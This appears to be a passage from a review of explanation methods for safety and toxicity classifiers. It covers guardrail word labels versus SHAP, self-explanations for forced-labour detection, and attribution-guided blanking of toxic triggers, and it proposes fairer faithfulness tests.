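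The word labeller beats SHAP by more than 20 points on every dataset, even though it is a separate network that never decides whether a prompt is safe and so has no decision to explain. GPT-4o-mini's labels are also an imperfect substitute for human judgement. On 50 prompts from each dataset, their chance-corrected agreement with one human expert was between 0.44 and 0.55.

Islam and Surdeanu tested faithfulness separately by masking the words the guardrail rated most clearly unsafe and reclassifying the prompts. On AEGIS2.0, the larger model's F1 score for unsafe prompts fell from 87.8 to 66.1 with one word masked, 50.3 with two and 37.8 with three. On WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered it only from 88.0 to 77.7. They conclude that the explanations are faithful.

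The falls on AEGIS2.0 show that the decision depends on the masked words, but not that the word output reflects how this guardrail reached its decision. Masking "kill" in "How to kill someone?" removes the danger from the request, so any competent classifier should become less confident. Masking words chosen by the separate word labeller might cause a similar fall. Islam and Surdeanu did not test this, nor did they mask random words or the words that SHAP chose.

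The design does not guarantee faithfulness either. Both outputs are computed from the same vectors, but the word labels play no part in the decision. After training, someone could remove the word output, or replace it with one that flags only punctuation, without changing any prompt's label. The shared encoder makes a connection between the flagged words and the decision likely, but that connection still needs to be tested. A fair comparison would separately mask the guardrail's words, SHAP's words and the same number of random words, and measure how each change affects the same classifier's decisions.

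### Sentiment against signs of forced labour

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, compared sentiment classification with a harder task, deciding whether a news article contains signs of forced labour. They asked four language models (two versions of Llama, plus Mistral and Mixtral) to classify each text and then list the words that supported the answer. They also applied layer-wise relevance propagation and checked both kinds of explanation against human annotations. They kept only correct answers and, for the news articles, only cases where the sign of forced labour was present. The study therefore doesn't cover explanations of why an article contains no such signs.

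Here is the agreement between the models' lists and people's choices, where 0 is chance.

| Task | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, English | 0.85–1.00 | 0.53–0.60 (Mixtral 0.32–0.35) |
| Physical and sexual violence | 0.90 | 0.24–0.44 |
| Abuse of vulnerability | 0.39–0.65 | 0.06–0.16 |

Violence has distinctive vocabulary, such as "harassment", while abuse of vulnerability involves common words such as "workers" and "labour", which appear throughout the collection. The models also classified abuse of vulnerability much less accurately, so part of the low agreement may come from how poorly they learned the category. Relevance propagation agreed with people slightly at best on sentiment and hardly at all on forced labour.

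Explanations that agreed more with people were not more faithful. Brandl and Eberle masked the words chosen by the models themselves, by relevance propagation and by human annotators, and masking each set lowered the probability of the answer by a broadly similar amount. Which set lowered it most depended on the task and model. Masking had more effect for violence than for abuse of vulnerability.

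Relevance propagation often gave its highest scores to parts of the instruction, such as the category definition, and masking these tokens had limited effect. These scores may be correct, since a prompted model needs the question to answer, but they do not help a reader who wants to know which part of the article mattered. The lists came from a follow-up request for words from the text, so the comparison is partly between answers to different questions.

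### Removing the triggers of toxic output

Zhang and colleagues used Attention Bias Optimization to reduce toxic language rather than to explain a safety decision. They gave Mistral 1,225 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations. For each prompt, they chose toxic words as the target, found the tokens in it that did most to make those words likely, and replaced those tokens with spaces. Mistral then wrote up to 20 tokens, and Perspective API, an automatic scoring service, rated the result.

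| Method that chose the tokens | Toxicity | Profanity | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| TDD | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| AT2 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Attention Bias Optimization | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.08 |

The optimised method has the lowest scores, but its lead over AT2 on overall toxicity is small. Blanking is a cleaner intervention than inserting a sentiment word, but the experiment has no control that blanks random tokens, and none that blanks every prompt word on a list of swear words. Blanking the listed words might work nearly as well without any attribution.

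As in the sentiment experiment, the attributions explain the text Mistral writes, not a classifier's decision. A token can lead Mistral to write abusive text without being abusive itself, so the best tokens to blank may differ from the tokens that would make a classifier flag the prompt.

### How different are the results from sentiment?

Attention Bias Optimization ranked first for both sentiment and toxicity, but the order of the other methods differed. AT2 ranked second for toxicity but last of the four for negative sentiment, where sampled Shapley values ranked second. The interventions differed as well as the tasks, so this is weak evidence that safety tasks need a different method.

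Wang and colleagues' removal tests also ranked the methods differently from tests on film reviews. Occlusion had higher comprehensiveness than KernelSHAP and integrated gradients on both toxicity classifiers, while Zhou and Shah found it lower than SHAP and integrated gradients on short reviews. The studies used different classifiers and implementations, and KernelSHAP is unstable with few samples. Occlusion and gradient norms did well again, however, when Wang and colleagues repeated their swap test on 1,000 tweets labelled by sentiment. How well an explanation detects reliance on group names may therefore depend more on the method than on the task.

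Few studies run both families of methods on one safety classifier. The comparison by Wang and colleagues is the broadest of those above, but the closest it comes to an optimisation-based method is KernelSHAP, a borderline case. Islam and Surdeanu report only plausibility scores for LIME and SHAP, and Joshi and colleagues leave SHAP out of their masking test.

A direct comparison would be feasible because many hateful posts are short enough for beam search. Researchers could run beam search, a learned mask, occlusion and gradients on one toxicity classifier, and report results separately for toxic and non-toxic predictions. They would need random words as a baseline and a removal test that none of the methods had optimised. Including posts with slurs, posts with harmless mentions of a group and posts with only implied hostility would show whether the best method depends on the kind of evidence.
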